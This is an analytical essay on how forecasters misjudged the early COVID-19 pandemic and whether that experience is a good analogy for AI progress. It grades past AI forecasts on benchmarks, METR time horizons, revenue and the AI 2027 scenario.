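Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians, epidemiologists and one virologist. Each person gave a best guess for each of four quantities, along with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

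| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

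If people had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75% of their ranges for each question would have contained the true number. Both groups were overconfident, the public much more so. Being good with numbers helped only a little. The quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test gave a median estimate of 25,000 deaths, and only 16% of their ranges for deaths contained the true number.

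The public's median forecast for infections was about 25 times too low, but they overestimated the share of infected people who would die by a factor of more than three. These errors partly canceled out, so their forecast for deaths was not much worse than the experts', which obscured how badly they had misjudged the spread.

These errors are an imperfect test of whether people understand exponential growth. The UK was already in lockdown, and the year's death toll depended on a second wave in the autumn, how governments responded to it, and a more transmissible variant. A respondent could have predicted the first wave correctly and still greatly underestimated the year's deaths. Recchia and colleagues also recruited their experts through social media, and they note that asking for a best guess first tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

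A German survey from mid-March 2020 shows how the public underestimated the early growth of COVID-19. Within 16 days, deaths had passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

### Why so many people expected too little

Trudi Lang and Rafael Ramirez of the Saïd Business School argue that treating exponential growth as linear encouraged Britain's gradual early response and delayed the expansion of testing. The German forecasts and the experiments on exponential growth bias fit this explanation. The explanation fits the British government's scientific advisers less well, because they were calculating with a doubling time.

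That doubling time came mostly from small amounts of early Chinese data. The first estimates appeared in prominent journals and other researchers kept citing them, although a few early studies had found faster growth. Pellis and colleagues also blame the attention scientists and the media gave to R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to stop the spread. R₀ leaves out how long each round of infection takes. One early study combined an R₀ of 2.2 with a doubling time of 7.4 days, but the same R₀ can give a doubling time of about three and a half days if people pass the virus on sooner.

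Too little testing caused a different error. If a country always detects the same share of infections, the case count still gives the right doubling time but understates how far the epidemic has spread. In March and April, McAndrew and Reich's experts thought the United States was detecting 6% to 16% of infections. Some later estimates put the share as low as 0.1% and implied at least 100 times as many infections in early March as the experts had thought. A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days if infections double every three days.

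Scientists were also unsure how often people with COVID-19 infected others before they felt ill, and early estimates varied widely. This determined whether isolating the sick would be enough or whether healthy people would have to stay at home too. In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a witness recalled that isolating the sick had been enough to end the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease, because people with SARS were most infectious when they had symptoms.

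It is harder to establish how much officials held back to avoid causing alarm. Berg and colleagues note that some heads of state played down the virus, but these leaders may have been trying to prevent panic or may have sincerely expected a small outbreak. The Inquiry's evidence points more to ministers relying on false assurances that the UK was well prepared. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on a UK survey in March 2020, found that health workers and the public both underestimated the pandemic's scale and length, and suggested that unclear government communication may have contributed.

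According to the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, the Inquiry found that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. Whitty preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic.

Finally, a government could understand the growth perfectly and still hesitate, because acting early would also do harm. Hallett accepts that lockdowns disrupted childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and damaged the economy. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) goes further, arguing that official statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response. A government that shuts schools when there are only a few hundred cases causes much of this harm immediately and can never show how many deaths it prevented.

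### Projections that were too high

In the spring of 2020, some widely reported projections greatly overshot. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, collected examples:

| Projection | What happened |
|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients in the hospital on April 10, as intensive care numbers began to fall |
| Over 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening | 896 deaths |
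| 350,000 American deaths by the end of June if states reopened | about 122,700 deaths |

The New York figures differ by a factor of 7.5, or slightly less than three doublings. New York's infections had been doubling about every three days, so about nine more days at that rate would have closed the gap. Growth slowed instead, as it did across Europe once people kept their distance.

A projection can turn out too high because people acted on it. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review, defends the early projections of deaths on these grounds. Modelers had calculated them assuming nobody intervened, and dire predictions can change behavior enough to reduce cases. A low death toll after a lockdown therefore does not prove such a projection wrong.

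This defense works less well for Georgia, where the forecast assumed reopening. Even there, it is debatable whether the state met that condition, because it kept its stay-at-home orders for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich's experts forecast 1,044 new cases a day in Georgia by mid-May if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual number was about 600, so they were much closer under either assumption.

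Ioannidis and colleagues think the models had deeper faults. Many used early estimates of the death rate that were too high, or assumed that everyone was equally likely to meet and infect everyone else. When some people have far more contacts than others, an epidemic can slow sooner because those people tend to be infected early. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. Over 30 days, cases grow 1,024-fold if they double every three days, but about 380-fold if they double every three and a half days.

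These are real weaknesses, but Ioannidis and colleagues were writing between June and August 2020, before the winter wave. By the end of the year, American deaths had passed every median from McAndrew and Reich's surveys. In the journal version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that criticizing a model is much easier than building one, and that some of their own forecasts had failed.

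Forecasting cases stayed difficult even when tests were plentiful. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead from August 2020 on. When cases were rising in winter 2020 and the later Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the true number less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same.

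### Outbreaks that faded

Earlier outbreaks gave people some reason to doubt the alarm in early 2020. SARS frightened much of the world in 2003, but it ended in six months and killed 774 people. The next year, a bird flu in Vietnam killed about 60% of the people who caught it, but there were only about 100 cases. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, modelers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths in the UK, and 457 people died. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% came within half of the actual death toll and four of the seven "best case" predictions were too high.

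If one alarming outbreak in 20 becomes a pandemic, an official who always predicts that the outbreak will fade is right 19 times and disastrously wrong once. The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb similarly argues that the typical outbreak is a poor guide to the danger because a few outbreaks cause most of the deaths. He thinks governments should not base decisions on a single predicted number. He and Pasquale Cirillo supported this argument with a study of 72 major epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues object that historians mostly record the outbreaks that killed many people, so the sample makes disasters look more common than they are.

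The two sides disagree less about what to do at the start of an outbreak. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that an immediate lockdown makes sense while tens of millions of deaths seem possible, but they want governments to reconsider as better data arrive. Taleb compares precautions to putting on a seat belt before an accident, and Ioannidis and colleagues reply that a long lockdown is more like banning all commuting.

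## Whether early COVID-19 is a good analogy for AI

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, compared AI to early COVID-19 in his essay *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and recalled that the whole world then changed in about three weeks. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. Two days after he posted the essay, X showed 73 million views, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) warns that X's counts are not always reliable.

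People compare AI to early COVID-19 to argue that steady doubling looks harmless until late, that a measured trend deserves more trust than a feeling that the outcome is absurd, and that governments act too late even with plenty of warning. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

### The arithmetic of doubling

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski imagines a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after about 46 minutes, but after 39 minutes it is still less than 1% full.

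The essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* applies this arithmetic to AI and credits the COVID comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill. Early in the pandemic, news outlets reassured readers that only about 300 people outside China had caught the virus, which was little comfort if the number was doubling every few days. Likewise, something that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. Twice a year rounds up the rate the essay gives for AI's time horizons, which is one doubling every seven months and would bring growth of about 145,000-fold in ten years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would grow about ten-billion-fold.

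Such enormous differences show how little we can conclude from the arithmetic alone. If the doubling continues, a quantity that is small today can be very large a few years later. But the arithmetic doesn't establish that the doubling will continue, or how large the quantity must get before it matters.

Shumer's three weeks are also a misleading guide to the speed of AI progress. In three weeks, infections that double every three days grow 128-fold, while time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 14%. Time horizons would take about two years to grow 128-fold at that rate. Public attention could still change as quickly as it did in March 2020, even if the technology doesn't.

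### Trusting a trend

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, used the comparison to defend extrapolation in an essay published on September 27, 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, he likened talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to the pandemic, when politicians and journalists still didn't take it seriously long after the trends had made its scale obvious. He thought people were making a similar mistake when they noticed AI's errors and concluded that it would never match humans.

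He also predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

The first prediction probably came true early by METR's 50% measure, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the best public models are now well past eight hours. At an 80% success rate, they probably still fall short of eight hours. Whether the second prediction comes true depends on what counts as matching an expert, since models do much better on benchmarks of job tasks than at work that calls for judgment. The third is not due for another year. So far, the results are good evidence that a measured trend can be extrapolated over a short period, but weaker evidence about what the trend means for actual jobs.

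MacAskill made the argument more generally in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he compared two ways to think about the future. One is to assume, as he once did, that we don't live at a special time and that long-run rates of progress will stay about the same. The other is to identify the trend driving events and extend it, even if the result conflicts with how the world has usually worked. In early 2020, taking the growth in infections seriously meant expecting daily life to change dramatically.

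MacAskill has informally tracked which approach predicts better, though he wishes he had kept a formal record. He thinks the second approach did better on the pandemic, the timing of the vaccine, solar power and AI, but he acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his current views.

The argument doesn't depend entirely on that tally. People's sense that a forecast is absurd is informative only if they find forecasts that fail absurd more often than forecasts that come true. Since most people underestimate exponential growth, they will find many correct forecasts absurd too. Suppose a forecast based on a steady trend has a 50% chance of being right, and people would find it absurd 95% of the time if it is wrong and 80% of the time if it is right. If they do find it absurd, its chance of being right falls only to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why absurdity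 is weak evidence against a steady trend. The starting 50% has to come from evidence about the trend itself, which the pandemic can't provide.

Scott Alexander draws a different lesson from the early pandemic in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). On February 20, 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count did pass that number. The stock market reached a record high that same February. Alexander concludes that even the best forecasters found the pandemic hard to predict, and that the people who responded well were mainly better at acting on a small chance of disaster. For example, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in early February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but still urged people to prepare.

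The superforecasters had to decide which trend to extend, as AI forecasters do. Most known cases were in China, where the lockdown was slowing the spread, while the outbreaks elsewhere were still small. If Alexander is right, the episode is a stronger reason to prepare for advanced AI than to be confident that it will arrive soon.

Some people who saw the trend kept quiet about it. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2020) apologized to a friend whose parents had caught the virus and admitted he had been too afraid of ridicule to warn people adequately.

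### Warnings and slow institutions

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna considered how governments would respond to AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 post that she labeled fairly speculative. In a slow takeoff, as Paul Christiano defines it, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a serious problem.

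Krakovna argued that COVID offered all of these opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had some experience from SARS, but it didn't prepare them for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. As late as March, people were still comparing it to flu, and dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic. Krakovna expects much the same with AI, so she is unsure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

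A later comment on the post suggests that smaller AI disasters might teach governments to respond better to larger ones, since governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. But the comment also notes that Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas, even though it already knew that early lockdowns work better.

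A two-month delay would matter far less with AI than it did with COVID-19, because AI time horizons double more slowly than cases did. Britain locked down two months after Hubei, and in that time something can double 20 times if it doubles every three days, but only about half a doubling happens at 3.6 months each. Governments rarely act that quickly without an emergency, though. If a law took three years to pass and the present pace continued, time horizons would double ten times before it took effect, growing about a thousandfold.

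Some early mistakes are also hard to reverse. In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, a talk at a forecasting conference, Patel (2024) gave the example of American testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention insisted on making its own test and then contaminated it, while the Food and Drug Administration stopped private laboratories from making theirs. By the time tests were widely available, the virus had spread. Patel suggested that letting a rival country steal a powerful model might be a similar mistake with AI. The American vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, was a great success, which Patel traced to work published in 2004 on how governments could guarantee drug companies a market for vaccines in an emergency.

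Patel also saw reasons why AI could be harder to respond to. No country gains from an Ebola outbreak, but a country may expect a great advantage from being first to build AGI. COVID also disrupted everyone's life almost immediately, whereas the average citizen may not have to do anything differently because of AI at first, so there may never be a month when everybody notices it. An audience member added that companies have a reason to release AI gradually so that the public doesn't react.

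### Counting infections and measuring AI

An epidemic has an obvious quantity to count, but Patel pointed out that whether AI growth is exponential depends on which measure one plots.

Epidemiologists also know why infections grow exponentially at first. Each infected person infects others, so the number of new infections rises with the number of existing ones. AI has begun to help build better AI, but its progress still depends on companies spending more and researchers finding new ideas, and neither has to continue at a steady rate. Even *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID.

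The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks. Case counts in early 2020 were also a proxy, in their case for infections, and Britain's scientific advisers got the doubling time wrong even though they knew the mechanism. Researchers checked the counts against hospital admissions, and analysts can make similar comparisons between measures of AI. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four such measures, it judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted data not used in the fit. This is a better test than how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to.

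Unlike COVID-19 hospital admissions, which mattered in themselves, a benchmark score matters only if it reflects something people want AI to do. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cautions that we don't know whether METR's trend extends to work that involves acting in the physical world or collecting data from it. A benchmark trend is therefore a good reason to expect higher scores on similar benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect AI to transform the economy.

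### Firms, laws and patients

Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* calls COVID "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions". AI, by contrast, reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Weeks, who has spent almost two years tracking how AI changes work, agrees in *Fact checking AI claims* that AI's capabilities are advancing fast but calls the February 2020 analogy "fundamentally wrong".

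Shumer partly accepts the point about adoption. He expects regulation, legal liability and institutional inertia to protect some jobs, but only for a while. MacAskill accepts it too. An AI might invent thousands of promising drugs, but people would still have to test them on patients and get them approved. An ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years.

The technology commentator John Coogan adds in *AI Is Not Covid* that AI's effects will be uneven. Anyone could catch COVID, so it made sense to warn everyone. But Coogan gives the example of a surgeon friend whose patients still want a human to hold the knife. Coogan thought February 2026 was too early for people whose work has little to do with software to make drastic changes.

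This objection is strong against Shumer's claim that nearly everyone is about to go through what programmers went through in 2025. It is weaker against forecasts of AGI, because an AI can have an ability long before most firms use it. AI companies can also use their own models for AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them.

Institutions affected the spread of COVID too, since infections grew more slowly once people kept their distance. The important difference is that most people wanted to slow the virus, while AI companies compete to go faster. That could change, and MacAskill thinks the strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that the public and governments may not want such rapid change. He notes that countries have been able to clone humans for quite some time but have held back, without a world government to stop them. He still expects the pressure to increase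 as the technology becomes cheaper and more countries can use it.

### Alarms that proved wrong

Anyone who compares AI with early COVID has chosen a case in which the alarm was justified. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several unjustified alarms. In 1964 a magazine announced that the world had entered an age of famine. In the early 1970s, writers thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion.

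The list also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which CSIS considers wrong because COVID killed 7 million people. This is a poor example because 7 million is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimates nearly 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

In CSIS's population example, the population kept growing as people expected, but the mass starvation that some inferred from that growth didn't happen. Similarly, AI's capabilities could keep improving at the present rate without having the effects that Shumer or anyone else expects.

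Ebola is a harder case for people who trust trends. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that people did not understand exponential growth and cited an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000, or about five doublings fewer. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Alexander doesn't count this against Tufekci, because she wanted governments to prepare for an outbreak that might become terrible, and her warnings may have helped contain it. She gave similar advice about COVID-19 in early 2020 and was right.

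That defends the advice but not the projection, which was wrong by a factor of more than 30. To find out how often extrapolation works, someone would have to collect many steady trends before knowing how they turned out. MacAskill's four successes and CSIS's failures were both selected, so neither set can give that rate.

### A curve that flattened

Coogan objects to the analogy mainly because infections followed a logistic curve. By his rough count, a billion people reported infections, and there aren't ten billion people on Earth to infect.

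But the comparison is with early COVID, when infections were still far below their ceiling. Going from 300 infections to a billion takes nearly 22 doublings. Someone who knew in February 2020 that the virus would eventually run out of people to infect still had good reason to worry about March.

The limit to AI's growth is much harder to estimate than COVID's. Coogan sees plenty of room for growth, since less than 1% of the energy people use goes to AI, but expects society to experience it as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. But developers could run short of good training data or new ideas long before they run short of energy. We therefore can't infer from COVID's early growth or its later history whether AI's growth will flatten soon.

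### Who gains from the comparison

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus calls Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and objects that Shumer gave no data on reliability. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes an online argument over whether the essay was an advertisement. Shumer disclosed that he builds and invests in AI. He also told readers to pay $20 a month for an AI subscription and to follow his account for advice on which model to use. Schrittwieser's employer also benefits when people believe AI will keep improving quickly.

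Most people who warned about the virus in 2020 had nothing comparable to sell. This difference is a good reason to discount claims that nobody else can check, such as Shumer's account of leaving an AI alone for four hours and returning to find the work finished and better than his own. It matters less for Schrittwieser's argument, because the time horizons he extrapolated come from METR, a nonprofit, and anyone can compare his predictions with what happened later.

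Some of Shumer's critics also have policy goals. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, favor tax credits for training workers and laws that protect people's right to use AI. They complain that opening with a deadly pandemic is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. They may be right about the politics, but that doesn't make the analogy inaccurate.

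### From the analogy to a year

In March 2020, British officials knew how many intensive care beds London had, so they could at least try to use COVID-19's growth rate to predict when the beds would run out. They predicted the wrong date because their estimate of the doubling time was wrong.

AI forecasters disagree about the doubling time as well, and they have no agreed threshold equivalent to the number of hospital beds. They can't learn from the pandemic what time horizon transformative AI would require, or how long firms would take to use it. Two forecasters who expect transformative AI in 2029 and 2055 could agree on every lesson of early COVID and still need evidence about AI to settle whose forecast is closer.

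## How earlier forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. A median forecast of 2047 means AGI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it, so AGI arriving in 2030 or 2060 would not prove the forecast wrong. Judging someone's probabilities takes many forecasts, to check, for example, whether about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, but each of these milestones can arrive only once.

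The same forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and achievements such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI's abilities improved faster than many recent predictions said they would, while predictions about its effects on society have a more mixed record.

### Where AI outran the forecasts

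In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions to come due. On four questions about AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
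|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent. They all depended on language models improving quickly, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

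Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Some readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he was too cautious. In August 2025 he forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

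Both of Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. The problems also change from quarter to quarter, which may be why Todd's figure for the same period is higher.

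Time horizons caught up with the forecasts of the institute's expert panel even sooner. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours, which looks about right, since METR's November results imply a little over five.

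Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualized revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. The AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054, but it solved one 28 years earlier. The expert panel did better, with its median member giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81%, while another quarter gave only 30%.

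AI solved one of these problems in September 2026. The median expert's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 implied only about a 7% chance of a solution that soon, if the chance was the same every year, though an early solution doesn't contradict the forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

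### The record of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, so the project can compare it with events. It expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means progress is keeping up with the scenario and 50% means progress is half as fast.

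In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

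The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. Averaging by category of prediction gives 58% to 66%. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this method a worse guide. The grade for time horizons was 104% against the trajectory their model implied but 66% against the one they published, because the published graph contained an error.

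*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The update includes new data, but it also leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one that had done so badly. Some of the rise may come from that omission. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

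The scenario did worse on politics and security. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that China does not seem to have merged its AI projects, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure against the most capable criminal hackers. The authors' largest error was expecting far more Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, though they now doubt that this survey question measured attention to AI well.

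A pace below 100% isn't quite a failure, because the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder, for example, was 2030, so he should have expected progress to run roughly as it has, moderately behind the scenario.

In August, Lifland and colleagues rated AI's contribution to the speed of AI research as one of the things furthest behind the scenario's schedule. In November, they calculated that it was five months ahead, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right. The reversal shows how uncertain such grades are when the quantity being graded is itself an estimate.

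### Where forecasters were right, or too bold

People who expected rapid progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people forecast how AI would do by the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
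| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% while the survey was running, and about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that. Even so, the forecasters expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd predicted in August 2025 for the end of 2026. They also tended to believe already in fast AI progress, so their success doesn't mean that forecasters in general predicted the pace correctly.

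Even forecasters who did well overall sometimes overestimated progress. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff member Jonas Vollmer ranked tenth, and his worst forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where he predicted too much progress. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st and overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

Forecasters in the same survey were less accurate outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

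Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This was fairly easy to predict, since both rarely change abruptly. But anyone who inferred from rapid gains on benchmarks that the economy would change just as fast has so far been wrong.

Some well-known optimists have missed their own dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses were also about 2025. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce during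 the year. The fourth dates from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

These verdicts depend partly on how one reads the prediction. A count of radiologists shows whether hospitals replaced them, not whether software reads scans better. Altman's miss is also debatable, since Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate to say that coding agents began to transform programming in 2025. Five predictions chosen because they were attention-grabbing don't show how often company leaders are right. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have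 done pretty well.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened about six years later and concluded that, overall, they had been "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. These findings can both be true because the 2016 milestones also included tasks such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, which AI was slower to master.

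Individual forecasts are often too confident, whether they predict fast or slow progress. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

### Did exponential growth bias cause the misses?

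Exponential growth bias probably explains some of the forecasts that underestimated progress, but not the largest misses. Unlike most participants in experiments on the bias, AI forecasters have to estimate the growth rate themselves. If their estimate is too low, they will underestimate progress even if they compound the rate correctly.

Todd found one mistake of each kind in his own forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

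Todd's other mistake was closer to the bias. He says he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. People can easily see the first rise as a gain of two percentage points and expect the next gain to take the score from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

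The expert panel's forecasts of time horizons show signs of both mistakes. The median forecast, growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, implies a doubling time of about seven months. In March 2025, METR estimated the same doubling time for the whole period since 2019, so the median forecast is consistent with expecting growth to return to its long-run average. Linear extrapolation could have given much the same answer, though, because exponential and linear growth differ little over a single doubling.

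A second question in the survey asked about a later date, where exponential and straight-line forecasts separate. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Continuing the experts' own short-term forecast exponentially would give September 2027, and continuing it as a straight line would give about September 2028, so their answer is later than both. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 falls almost exactly on the straight line through their own short-term forecast. This looks very much like exponential growth bias among people who forecast seriously. It isn't conclusive, because some may have had good reasons to expect growth to slow, or may have allowed time for METR to build tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon.

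Revenue is a clearer case of people thinking exponentially but assuming too low a growth rate. Many of the AI Digest forecasters who explained their answers multiplied revenue by two or three for the year. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they saw, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The outdated starting figure and the low growth rate each account for roughly half of the miss. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

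A benchmark score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. A common way to allow for this is to track the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of getting a question right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds double every few months. Its scores will be about 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The model improves at a steady rate, but its score rises by two points in the first step and 17 in the steepest one. Anyone who extends the early gains in percentage points will forecast too low, and will then think that progress has sped up.

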